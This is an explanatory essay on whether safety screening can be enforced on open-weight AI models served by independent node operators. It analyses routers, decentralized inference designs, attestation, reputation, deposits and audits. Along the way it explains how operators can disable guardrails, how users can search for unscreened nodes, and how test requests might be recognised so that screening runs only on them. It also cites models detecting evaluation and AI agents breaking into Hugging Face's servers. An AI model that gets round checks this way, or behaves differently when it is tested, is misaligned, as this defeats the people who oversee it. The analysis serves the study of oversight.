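# Can safety rules be enforced on AI nodes that their operators can modify?

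## Open weights, nodes and operators

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with components such as source code and training data, and with the freedom to use and change them for any purpose. Most of the powerful models that people loosely describe as open source are only open-weight, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it and pass on the altered copy. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but once it has published the weights, it cannot take them back.

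A developer that keeps its weights private has some control over how its models are used. Anthropic runs its Claude models under its own oversight and has banned and reported accounts that misused them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer of an open-weight model does not see the requests and has no accounts to close. A safety rule then has to bind the operator, the person or firm that controls the machine running the model. A node is that machine, or a group of machines under one owner. Its operator can change any software on it, including the software that applies the safety rule.

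### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has a medical question but no computer powerful enough to run a large model. The user sends the question to an online service, which passes it to a stranger's node.

The question first goes to a router, a program that picks a model and a provider for each request. OpenRouter, one of the largest, reports handling more than 300 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a month for over 10 million users. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three points at which a dishonest router can cheat. It can send the medical question to a cheap model while claiming to use a specialist service. It can delete one of the user's instructions or insert others before passing the question on. When the answer comes back, it can alter the text or put the name of an expensive model on the output of a cheap one. The user sees only the final text and cannot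 tell whether a poor answer comes from a cheating router or an ordinary weakness of the model.

Yao and colleagues close these openings with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and with a certificate that the model's provider signs. They assume that providers are honest and do not collude with the router, but the honesty of a stranger running a node is in doubt. Their guarantee also does not cover whether an answer is safe.

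At the node, a serving program receives the text and may put the operator's own instructions in front of it. If the operator has installed a screening program, the text goes there next. This program, which some papers call a guardrail, reads requests or answers and blocks those that break a safety rule. It is separate from the model, whose weights may also carry a trained tendency to refuse. The model computes an answer, the screening program may read that too, and the serving program sends it back to the user through the router.

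The operator can change all of these parts. A modified serving program can skip the call to the screening program, or make the call and ignore the result. The operator can shorten the list of forbidden subjects, rewrite the instructions that precede the question, and edit the answer before sending it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that on open-weight models, external safeguards such as content filters "can be trivially disabled". The operator can also load a smaller, compressed or retrained model and keep the advertised name, a practice known as model substitution. The operator cannot change what is outside the node, which is the user's own device and, where another firm runs it, the router.

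### Three settings

In the simplest setting, one person runs a model alone, as both user and operator, with no router. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is like a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Nobody else sees the requests, so nobody else can check whether screening ran.

The medical question concerns a different setting, a network that sends requests to independent nodes. Many such networks are permissionless, meaning anyone may join as an operator without approval. *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a design for one. It is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the Internet's technical standards. It has not been adopted as a standard,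 and it leaves the protocols to later documents.

A large model often does not fit on a single server, while many smaller machines stand idle. The design therefore gives different nodes different layers of the model, which are the successive stages of its computation. Each node computes its layers and sends the intermediate numbers to the next, and the whole chain runs again for every token of the answer, so a medical question may pass through machines run by several strangers.

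Wang and colleagues separate computation from enforcement, because checking each step before starting the next would make the service too slow to use. To join, an operator generates a cryptographic key, which serves as the node's identity, and locks up a deposit. Before revealing a result, the node signs a commitment stating the input it used, the layer it ran and the deadline. For important steps, several nodes may do the same work so that mismatches show up quickly. A slower process then examines the signed records, pays the nodes that did their work, and confiscates some or all of the deposit of any node that provably did not, a penalty known as slashing.

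The same process updates each node's reputation, a score that summarises how the node has behaved and that others consult before they send it more work. In the March draft, the score reflects correct results, punctuality, availability and speed. A node with a poor score gets fewer tasks and lower pay, and is eventually excluded.

The design has to withstand "faulty, rational, and malicious participants" and assumes no special hardware. It lists wrong or late results, contradictory statements, unearned rewards and attacks on the service as misconduct, but not harmful answers. The draft mentions that others might check compliance with policy afterwards, but doesn't say which policy. A node that faithfully runs a model with no safeguards, for a client who chose that model, seems to break no rule that carries a penalty.

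An August 2026 revision of *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for a safety rule. Each request points to a manifest, a signed list of everything that makes up the model, including safety components. A network can also require a result to follow a stated policy to count as correct. Somebody still has to add the policy, and the revision lets each network decide who may do so or change it later. Since the client selects the manifest, a client who wants no screening can look for a manifest without it.

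Wang and colleagues also claim less for these mechanisms in the revision. In March, they expected early detection and economic deterrence to keep wrong results rare. By August, they warned that a deposit neither prevents collusion nor establishes that a node computed correctly, and that operators can build up a reputation and then cheat on selected valuable requests. They added that a node's signature shows who made a statement but not whether the computation took place.

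Other designs rely on special hardware. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) advocates one such network, Atoma. Its nodes can offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. A TEE should prevent the operator from reading or altering a program running inside it, even though the operator owns the machine.

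Remote attestation lets a distant party check which program a TEE has loaded. The hardware or a cloud platform signs a statement identifying the program by its measurement, a hash that changes if the code changes. The verifier is whoever checks this statement before relying on the node. In one version of Atoma's design, the user's own software checks it before sending the question. Atoma does this to keep the user's data from the operator, and the network routes a request to a TEE when the user asks for privacy. The same hardware could in principle run a screening program, but only on nodes that offer the hardware and for users who ask for it.

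In the third setting, software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and make payments without a person approving each step, hire one another through public registries. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for such registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain. One registry gives each agent an identity, another collects feedback from clients, and a third records independent checks of an agent's work. Trust in an agent can rest on client feedback, on checks by validators who repeat the job with their own money at stake, or on attestation from a TEE. *ERC-8004* proposes choosing among these according to the value at risk, which is low for ordering a pizza and high for a medical diagnosis.

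If the medical question is handled this way, an agent acting for the user looks up agents that advertise medical knowledge, reads feedback on them, hires and pays one, and leaves its own feedback. The registry entry describes the agent in its owner's words and does not fix which model runs or on whose machine. The owner can also transfer the identity to someone else. The standard went live in January 2026, and by mid-May Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains they studied, so feedback was the only record of agents' conduct in the standard's registries there.

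### Four meanings of enforcement

Enforcing a safety rule can mean preventing violations, detecting them, punishing them or excluding violators. A mechanism may do one of these and fail at the rest.

To keep a forbidden answer from reaching anyone, the check has to finish before the answer is sent. Wang and colleagues state that a later check cannot take back an output that a client has already acted on. Applications that need prevention must therefore run the check during the computation or use a trusted execution path, both of which add delay.

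Detection means someone learns of the violation, perhaps long afterwards, and has evidence for it. Two contradictory signed statements from the same node about the same step are good evidence, but a missing reply is not, because the network may have lost it.

Besides detecting a violation, punishing it requires proof of who was responsible, something of value to take away, and a party with the authority to take it. Under the August revision, slow or absent nodes receive lower pay or fewer assignments, and nodes lose their deposits only for violations established by objective evidence. If nodes lost their deposits for lateness alone, an attacker could penalize an honest node by delaying its traffic.

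Exclusion means the network stops sending work to the violator. Operators generate their own identities, so an excluded operator can return under a new one unless joining costs something. Multiple identities controlled by one party are called Sybil identities. An excluded operator also keeps the machine and the weights, so it can still serve anyone who connects directly.

Which of the four are possible depends on the setting. A network has records to inspect, deposits to confiscate and work to withhold. When a person runs a model alone, a violation can be detected only after it has some effect in the outside world, and punishment is left to the law.

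### Why people want control, and three kinds of operator

Tse and colleagues list several ordinary reasons to run a model that no one else can switch off or inspect. A hospital or firm can keep sensitive data on site, and a model on a local machine works without a reliable Internet connection. Speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Some safety research requires direct access to the weights, which a paid online service does not give. Companies and governments also want to avoid depending on a few suppliers.

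In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging "real and distinct risks". Days later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded that he doubted the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

The argument from privacy holds for people who run their own nodes, but it is much weaker for the user with the medical question, whose words reach a stranger's machine. Wang and colleagues warn that splitting a model among several nodes does not by itself keep a request confidential, because the intermediate numbers can still reveal what the user wrote.

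Operators also differ in what they want from a safety rule, and three kinds recur in the evidence. The careless operator has nothing against the rule but breaks it by accident. Retraining a model on harmless, commonly used data can weaken its safeguards, as Tse and colleagues note, and a developer's later fix helps only if the operator installs it. Good default settings provide much of the protection against such accidents. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly says that safeguards anyone can trivially disable can still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that developers can build them into products.

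The cost-cutting operator saves money by running a smaller model under a larger one's name or by leaving out the screening program. The March draft calls this kind of participant "rational". The operator's interests conflict with those of the user, who paid for the advertised model, may want the screening too, and so has a reason to demand evidence. Deposits, spot checks and attestation all suit this case best.

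The third operator wants screening off and removes it on purpose. Demand for this is sizable. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing. Some people who want such models intend harm, but others do not. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because the guardrails on closed models misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attack.

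In this case, it is hard to find anyone to verify that screening ran. The operator's clients may have chosen the node because it does not screen, and those clients will not ask for an attestation. This operator also does not match the March draft's "malicious" participant, who corrupts results or disrupts the service, because a node without screening can still deliver what its clients ordered on time and earn an excellent reputation.

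## Why a check on the operator's own machine can be skipped

Computer security has had a test for programs that enforce rules since the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that a user could write a program to alter the operating system and bypass its controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented a panel of specialists' solution, called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and entries such as "read" or "write".

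Anderson sets three conditions for the mechanism that does the comparing. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that users can alter provides no protection. It must always be invoked, and any program that may bypass it becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

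The HIS 635, a Honeywell mainframe of the time, met none of the three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read from or write to a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that limit switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and testers had broken into it more than once.

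### The three conditions on a node

A screening program is certain to check every request only if every request has to pass through it. An operator's node can't guarantee this, because the weights are a file that the operator can load into a serving program without the check.

Operators can tamper with screening on their own nodes because they can change any software there. A developer might add a second program to detect such changes, but the operator could alter that program too, since it would run on the same machine.

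Safety screening can partly meet the size condition. A list of banned words is easy to inspect but misses anything worded differently. Screening programs that judge meaning are usually trained models, and nobody can test a model on every request a person might type. The code that calls the screening program and holds back a blocked answer can be much shorter, perhaps short enough to verify. Verifying that code would show that screening ran, but not that it judged correctly.

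Anderson states that the reference monitor assumes the machine is physically protected. The Air Force owned its computers and wanted the rule enforced, and the people it distrusted were only users. On an AI node, the untrusted party is the operator, who owns the computer, so better screening software does not provide the missing physical protection.

The rest of the network cannot verify that a node ran a check by asking the node. Anderson warned that computers in a network accept one another's messages on the "questionable basis" that the sender is secure, and that a malicious user who controls one node may compromise the whole network. If an ordinary node attaches a note to its answer stating that screening ran, the recipient has no evidence of this beyond the operator's claim.

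### Hiding the check inside the program

A developer might try to hide the check by combining it with the model in one unreadable program, which the operator might be unable to separate. Encryption does not keep a program unreadable to the operator of an ordinary computer. In a discussion of copy protection, the computer scientists Tygar and Yee explain that the machine must hold the decrypted program in memory to run it, and nothing guarantees that the owner's operating system will keep that copy private.

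Obfuscation, a more ambitious idea, turns a program into another that gives the same outputs but that nobody can understand. In the ideal version, which cryptographers call a virtual black box, a person with the obfuscated code and a realistic amount of computing power could learn only what they could learn by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) prove in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, that no method can do this for every program.

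The proof relies on two programs that share two long secret numbers, α and β. The first, the vault, returns β when its input is α and zero otherwise. The second, the tester, takes a program's code as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only send inputs to the vault has almost no chance of guessing α, so the vault looks to them like a program that always returns zero. But anyone with the vault's code can give it to the tester and get a 1. This works even if the code is scrambled, because a scrambled vault must still return β when its input is α, so the code still reveals something that inputs and outputs alone do not.

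Barak and colleagues also construct single programs whose source code anyone can recover from any working version. Their result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and it extends to obfuscated programs that give the right answer only with high probability.

The counterexample is, in the paper's words, "somewhat contrived". The proof leaves open whether obfuscation could work for some useful class of programs, and it does not show that an operator could always separate screening from a model if a developer had fused the two.

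Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs. For years every construction relied on mathematical assumptions invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed that four long-studied assumptions are enough.

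That settled much of the theoretical question, but practice lags behind. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, conceded in June 2026 that a secure and usable version remained out of reach. The weaker goal also covers only pairs of programs that behave identically, so it does not by itself guarantee that an operator could never extract the unscreened model from a scrambled bundle.

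Operators of open-weight models can skip screening however the dispute over obfuscation is resolved, because they already have the weights in readable form. They can run the model without installing the screening program, so they do not need to break or understand it.

### Who would do the checking

Whether anyone notices the missing program depends on who wanted it there.

Suppose the user with the medical question wants screening and the operator skips it to save money. The user's software is then the natural verifier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys techniques for a user who doubts that an answer came from the advertised program. The machine returns a certificate with the answer, and forging one is practically impossible as long as the underlying cryptography is secure. Other software that relies on the answer can also check the certificate, so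 a hospital's system could refuse medical answers that arrive without one.

Such a certificate could show that a particular screening program read the medical answer, but not that the program would detect a dangerous dose. Allen and colleagues give the similar example of a system that fetches a weather report and can prove which website the report came from, but not that it is raining.

The operator may instead want screening while a user tries to get around it, perhaps by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Here the operator is the verifier and can inspect every request. This is close to the Air Force's situation, in which the computer's owner was trusted but a user might not be. Anderson thought that even the machines of 1972 could host a secure database if users could only send it queries and everyone who designed and maintained it was trustworthy. Users of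 a hosted model can usually do little more than send text, so the operator can make sure that the check always runs. The check may still miss a disguised request, and a user who gets a refusal can try another node.

In other cases, neither the user nor the operator wants screening, and the harm falls on someone else. A fraudster might order hundreds of letters in a bank's name from a node that advertises having no filters. The people who receive the letters never see the request and can't tell which node handled it, even if they suspect a model wrote them. The fraudster and the operator could produce a certificate but have no reason to. A verifier would have to come from outside the exchange, such as the network, if it requires evidence before sending the node any work, or a company that hosts the machine or handles the payments.

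When the user and the operator are the same person, that person would be sending the certificate to themselves. An outsider could check only by gaining access to the computer or by controlling something the person needs to run the model. If the person already has the computer and the weights, ordinarily no outsider can do either.

### When most nodes comply

A network might persuade nearly all of its operators to screen and still leave a determined user with little to overcome. Let q be the share of nodes that do not screen, and suppose the network sends each request to a node at random. One try reaches a screening node with probability 1 − q. If the tries are independent, all k of them do so with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of finding at least one node without screening is therefore

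1 − (1 − q)^k.

If 2% of nodes do not screen requests, 100 tries give about an 87% chance of finding one of them. The search takes 50 tries on average, and a short program can run it unattended.

| Share of nodes without screening | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

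Cutting the share of nodes that do not screen from 2% to 0.1% makes the average search for one twenty times as long, and a network can make searching harder still by charging for each request or limiting the number of requests. In a small network, however, a user who can avoid repeating nodes will need fewer tries on average than the formula suggests. If 2 nodes out of 100 do not screen, that user will reach one of them by the 99th try at the latest.

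The formula gives the chance of finding an unscreened node, which is not quite the chance of getting a forbidden answer. The model on an unscreened node may still refuse because of its training, and a node that does screen may let the request through by mistake. If all nodes run the same screening program, sending the same words to different nodes will mostly get the same screening result, so the user has to vary the request instead of the node.

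Users need to search only if they don't know where the unscreened nodes are. With a public list of those nodes, one try is enough whatever the value of q, as long as the listed nodes can handle the demand. Operators who want such customers have a reason to list themselves. For people with the list, a rise in compliance from 98% to 99.9% makes no difference unless it closes the nodes they use.

The same arithmetic works against users who want screening. If a clinic sends 100 questions to random nodes, and 2% of nodes do not screen, there is an 87% chance that at least one question goes unscreened. If the network lets clients choose their node, the clinic can avoid this by verifying one node and using only that one.

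### What a condition can withhold

A rule that tells operators to screen requests has force only if something happens when they do not. Let w be what an operator gains from a thing that someone else provides on condition that the node screens. Let a be the gain from the best substitute available without that condition, and let c be the cost of complying, including the extra computing and the customers who leave because of refusals. An operator who cares only about profit will comply if

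w − a > c.

With published weights, the substitute is an identical copy, so a equals w and the left side is zero. The operator then benefits from skipping the screening if the screening is any burden. A condition binds an operator only if the operator must meet it to get something unavailable elsewhere.

A developer can withhold model weights from nodes that skip the check, as long as it has not published them. It could send the weights out encrypted and release the key only after the node's hardware has attested that the screening program is loaded. An operator without the key could still use the best comparable open-weight model, which sets the value of a, so the developer's leverage weakens as open models catch up. The developer loses that leverage entirely if one operator extracts the decrypted weights and passes them on.

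A network can also withhold customers by sending requests only to nodes that supply evidence of screening. This matters much less to an operator who has their own clients than to one who depends on the network for business. Payment works the same way, whether the network withholds a fee or confiscates a deposit. Unlike a decryption key, customers and fees have to be supplied continually, so the network can withhold them even from an operator who has received them before.

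*One-Time Programs*, a cryptography paper by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, illustrates the principle with programs that their holder can run on only one input. Software alone cannot impose this limit, because the holder can copy the program and run the copy. The paper's solution adds small memory devices, each containing two secret keys. For each bit of the input, the holder asks a device for one of its keys, and the device releases that key and never gives out the other.

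In this design, the holder can read and change all the software. The limit still holds because the software cannot compute a result without the keys, and the devices release only enough of them for one input. The devices would restrict nobody if an ordinary version of the same program were also available. A screening rule attached to published weights has the same weakness, because people can run the weights without the rule.

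Withholding also works only if the verifier can tell whether the operator complied. Otherwise the operator can collect the fee and skip the screening. A user who wants screening has a reason to check and can take their business elsewhere. In the case of the fraudulent letters, an outside verifier might have evidence that the node does not screen but no way to pressure the node, because its income comes from customers who don't want screening. A person running a downloaded model at home doesn't need customers or payment.

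### What default settings still do

The inequality describes operators who weigh up whether to comply. Many operators probably never do, and simply install a serving program and keep its default settings. Anderson complained that the controls in commercial systems existed only to contain accidents and errors, because their designers had not imagined a deliberate attack. Screening that a serving program turns on by default is this kind of control. It is useless against a deliberate attacker, but still worth having because it can contain accidents.

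Whether screening is on by default could make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of operators would remove screening if the software came with it, and 20% would install it if the software came without it. An ordinary request sent to a random node would then have a 2% chance of going unscreened in the first case and an 80% chance in the second.

Screening by default also makes casual misuse take more effort. With the same invented figures, a person who gives up after three tries has about a 6% chance of finding an unscreened node, compared with 99% when screening is not the default. Someone acting on impulse may well give up that soon, but someone prepared to send a few hundred requests will keep trying.

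This protection lasts only while removing the screening takes some effort. Once one person publishes a serving program without the check, or a copy of the model altered to stop refusing, others need only download it. A careless operator who installs the altered version will leave its defaults in place too.

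## What theory says about reputation, deposits and audits

A network that relies on reputation needs a rule for turning the results of past jobs into a score. The simplest is a running average. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, use one to rate the people who audit AI reasoning in their proposed network, and a network could rate its nodes the same way. After each job, the score becomes

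0.9 × old score + 0.1 × result,

where the result is 1 for a good job and 0 for a bad one. A node that starts at 0.5 and does ten good jobs reaches 0.83. One bad job lowers its score to 0.74, and four more good ones restore it.

The results behind a reputation score can come from a customer who rates the answer, another node that repeats the work, or an auditor who examines it. If nobody notices that the node skipped screening, the job counts as a success. The score is also unreliable if one operator can run several nodes under different names or pose as its own satisfied customers.

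### One operator with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether a network can establish that two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. In its model, the parties know each other only through messages, and every message arrives. Real networks are less reliable, so the paper's negative results apply to them at least as strongly.

Without a trusted authority, the only direct way to test whether two identities are separate parties is to give them a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. For AI nodes, the natural task is running a model. If the smallest acceptable node has one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, an operator with 100 GPUs can pass as 100 nodes. Douceur proves that, in general, a party with ρ times the minimum resources can present ρ identities. If the network tests its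 nodes one after another, even this limit disappears, because a single GPU can pass the test under each name in turn.

Letting established nodes vouch for newcomers does not stop one operator from acquiring many identities. If q nodes must vouch for each newcomer, an operator with q identities can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that to prevent this without an authority, all parties would need nearly equal resources, and the network would have to test every identity at the same time and require more vouchers than there are dishonest parties. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

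A deposit passes part of this test because money locked up for one identity cannot back another at the same time. An operator therefore can't reuse a deposit across identities the way it can reuse a GPU. But a rich operator can still have as many identities as it can fund deposits for.

A check that compares several nodes is weaker when one operator can hold many identities. Suppose a network can cope with a third of its identities being dishonest. If each dishonest operator can hold ten identities, the network can cope with only one such operator for every thirty identities.

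Douceur's remedy is an authority that gives each party one identity. The authority can be an office that issues certificates or a company that builds cryptographic keys into hardware. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. A network that adopted this remedy would also no longer be permissionless.

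### The price of a fresh start

An operator can also use one identity at a time and drop it when its record turns bad. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game where players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cooperates, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. In every round some players leave, an equal number arrive, and anyone may take a new name for free.

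If players have permanent names, they can sustain nearly full cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheater who can freely take a new name avoids this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could instead agree that everyone stops cooperating after any cheating, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for the whole population.

A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate while established players often cheat them, so a player who discards a good name has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If a share α of the players is new in each round, the average gain per round falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), which is 0.95 when a tenth of the players are new. The loss falls on honest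 newcomers because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheaters.

A new AI node might pay its dues by accepting lower pay or fewer jobs at first. Many networks would probably start new nodes on small jobs, but Friedman and Resnick find that this wastes more than a scheme in which whatever newcomers lose goes to established players.

Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which would let players trust newcomers immediately. But players differ in wealth. If a rich player minds a fee one hundredth as much as a poor player does, a fee large enough to deter the rich from cheating keeps the poor out. A refundable bond, much like the deposit on an AI network, has another drawback, because a central authority must decide who has misbehaved.

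They prefer a certificate that each person can obtain only once per community. Cryptography can hide from the issuer which name belongs to which person, so players keep their privacy but cannot start over under a second certified name. Newcomers then no longer have to pay dues. The scheme still needs an issuer that can recognise people it has already served, and Douceur found that a network could not do without this kind of authority.

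### Scores that fake feedback cannot raise

An operator can also use false identities to praise its own node. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) treats feedback as a map in which each participant is a point and each rating is an arrow from one participant to another. A reputation function turns this map into scores. Traupman explains that the function is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged. The scores then depend only on the pattern of ratings, and no participant has a special status.

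Cheng and Friedman prove that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities, because an operator can copy the whole network. The operator creates a false identity for every participant and has these identities rate one another exactly as the real ones do. The network of ratings then has two identical halves. A symmetric function must score matching nodes equally, so the false copy of the most trusted node gets the same score as the original.

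A reputation system can resist fake identities if it calculates scores from one participant's point of view. Suppose a clinic trusts two hospitals, which have rated an operator's node at 2 and 1. If trust passes only along ratings, and each rating limits how much can pass, the node can score at most 3. The operator can create a thousand identities that praise one another, but the clinic's trust can reach them only through the two hospitals, so none can score above 3. All thousand could score 3, however, so the clinic might still mistake one operator for many. An honest newcomer whom neither hospital has rated scores zero.

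Cheng and Friedman's results apply to a fixed map, but operators on a live network can change their behaviour once they have earned a good score. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) argue that every reputation mechanism proposed so far lacks at least one of three properties: working without a trusted party, resisting Sybil identities, and covering any type of contribution. A network whose scores cover screening must therefore rely on a trusted party or accept some false feedback. Researchers have already measured manipulation in live registries.

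A reputation score reflects what the raters want, even if nobody can manipulate it. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for groups with incompatible preferences. Such a system would help clinics find nodes that screen answers, but it would also help people who want unscreened answers find nodes that reliably provide them.

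### How much an operator must stand to lose

Suppose an operator gains g on a job by skipping screening. This includes the computing it saves and anything extra the customer pays for an unfiltered answer. The network audits the job with probability a, and an audit catches a violation with probability d. An operator that gets caught loses its deposit S and future earnings worth V. Its average loss from skipping is the chance of getting caught, a × d, times S + V. An operator that cares only about average profit will therefore comply if

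a × d × (S + V) ≥ g.

If the network audits 1% of jobs and an audit catches a violation half the time, each violation has a 1 in 200 chance of being punished. An operator is then deterred only if it stands to lose at least 200 times what it would gain.

| Share of jobs audited | Chance an audit catches a violation | Needed at risk for a $0.01 gain | Needed at risk for a $5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
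| 10% | 50% | $0.20 | $100 |
| 1% | 50% | $2 | $1,000 |
| 1% | 5% | $20 | $10,000 |

These sums look manageable when the savings on computing are small, but the condition assumes that the network can punish one violation before the operator commits the next. If audit results take a day, an operator might skip screening on 1,000 jobs in the meantime. Saving a cent on each job, it would gain $10. It would almost certainly get caught, but it would have only $2 to lose. The network would need the operator to have about $10 at risk, or would have to withhold payment until the audits finished.

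V is smaller when a punished operator can easily return under a new name. A node that earns $1 a day loses $365 over the next year if its operator can never return, but only $15 if the operator can return and earn half pay for 30 days. With a 1 in 200 chance of punishment, losing $365 deters gains of up to about $1.83, while losing $15 deters gains of up to 7.5 cents. If newcomers get the same work and pay as established nodes, V is zero. The network can raise V by treating newcomers worse, but this also burdens honest newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick described. An operator can reduce its loss further by building up a good score under a spare name in advance.

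The deposit does not shrink in this way, so a network might demand a large one, but honest operators would then lose more from mistaken verdicts. Suppose 2% of audits of honest jobs wrongly find a violation. With $1,000 at risk and 1% of jobs audited, an honest operator loses 20 cents per job on average, which may be more than the job pays.

Customers can also raise g by paying the operator more to break the rules. In the table, $1,000 at risk deters only gains of up to $5, so a fraudster who wants a bank's letters forged can offer the operator $6.

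### Why harm is harder to punish than error

The deterrence condition works best against model substitution, because the cheated customer has reason to complain. An auditor can rerun the request or apply other technical checks, and a refund makes up for much of the loss.

The fraudster who ordered the bank letters has no complaint and gives the node a good rating, so the violation raises the node's reputation. An auditor has to find the violation without the customer's help, either by examining past requests that the customer and the operator would rather keep private or by posing as a customer and sending test requests.

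The operator may recognise the tests. They might come from new accounts, resemble published test questions or ask for something forbidden more bluntly than a real customer would. The operator can then run the screening program only on those requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which language models detected that someone was evaluating them, so an operator might be able to use a model to sort the requests. If the operator spots nine tests out of ten, the chance that an audit catches a violation falls from 50% to 5%. The deposit and future earnings at risk must then be ten times as large, as in the last row of the table.

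An auditor who has obtained a suspicious answer still has to show that it broke the rule. Tomašev and colleagues separate tasks with objective criteria for success, which binary contracts can govern, from tasks where success depends on preference. Many questions of harm fall between the two. Most people would agree that forged bank letters are harmful, but doctors might disagree about whether the answer to a medical question was too risky to give. Huang and colleagues assume that human experts reach a wrong verdict about 30% of the time. If three such experts vote independently, the majority is still wrong about 22% of the time. More experts would reduce random error but would not settle a disagreement about what the rule should forbid.

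The network then has to choose which errors to accept. If it confiscates deposits in disputed cases, it will punish some honest operators. If it acts only on clear evidence, as Wang and colleagues propose for their network, it will catch fewer violations, and operators will have to put more at risk.

Even a correct verdict comes after the answer has left the node. The threat of losing a deposit may discourage an operator that expects to handle thousands of small jobs, and excluding a violator prevents it from committing later violations on that network. But confiscating the deposit does not bring back letters that have already reached the bank's customers. Victims receive compensation only if the network can identify them and pays them out of the deposit. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on tasks with irreversible effects. If a single answer could cause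 severe harm, a network that relies on punishment has to deter even the first violation.

### What the designs of 2026 add

Newer designs are meant to make the evidence behind a score more informative. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work and giving more weight to stricter checks. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, measured by automated tests. A second agent has completed only 50 debugging jobs, but also 30 expert-reviewed security audits with an 85% success rate. For a new security audit, the system prefers the second agent and ignores the first one's debugging record.

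A network could keep a separate record for screening in the same way. Satisfied customers then couldn't raise a node's screening score by praising its speed or writing. The score would depend on audits, which someone would have to commission and pay for. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that agents can learn to pass familiar tests, and suggest generating new ones. They also note that reviewers disagree or may collude with the agents they judge, and that agents without a history are hard to rate. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, so it doesn't estimate how much these measures would raise the chance of catching a violation.

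Another approach is to publish the evidence so that anyone can recompute the verdict. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a protocol that would let outsiders check whether a marketplace or registry had applied its own admission rules. It combines five conditions that are meant to be hard to fake together. In the version planned for live use, at least 101 parties must rely on the registry and form at least four independent clusters. No party may hold more than 10% of the voting weight and no cluster more than 33%, and 31 days must pass without a valid objection. The protocol measures independence by who endorses whom, because an operator can describe its false identities however it likes.

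This makes it harder for whoever keeps the scores to cheat, but none of the five conditions concerns what a node did with a request. In Kroehl's system, both parties to a job sign its record. The fraudster and the operator would have no reason to refuse, so their job would be recorded as a success, with signatures anyone could verify.

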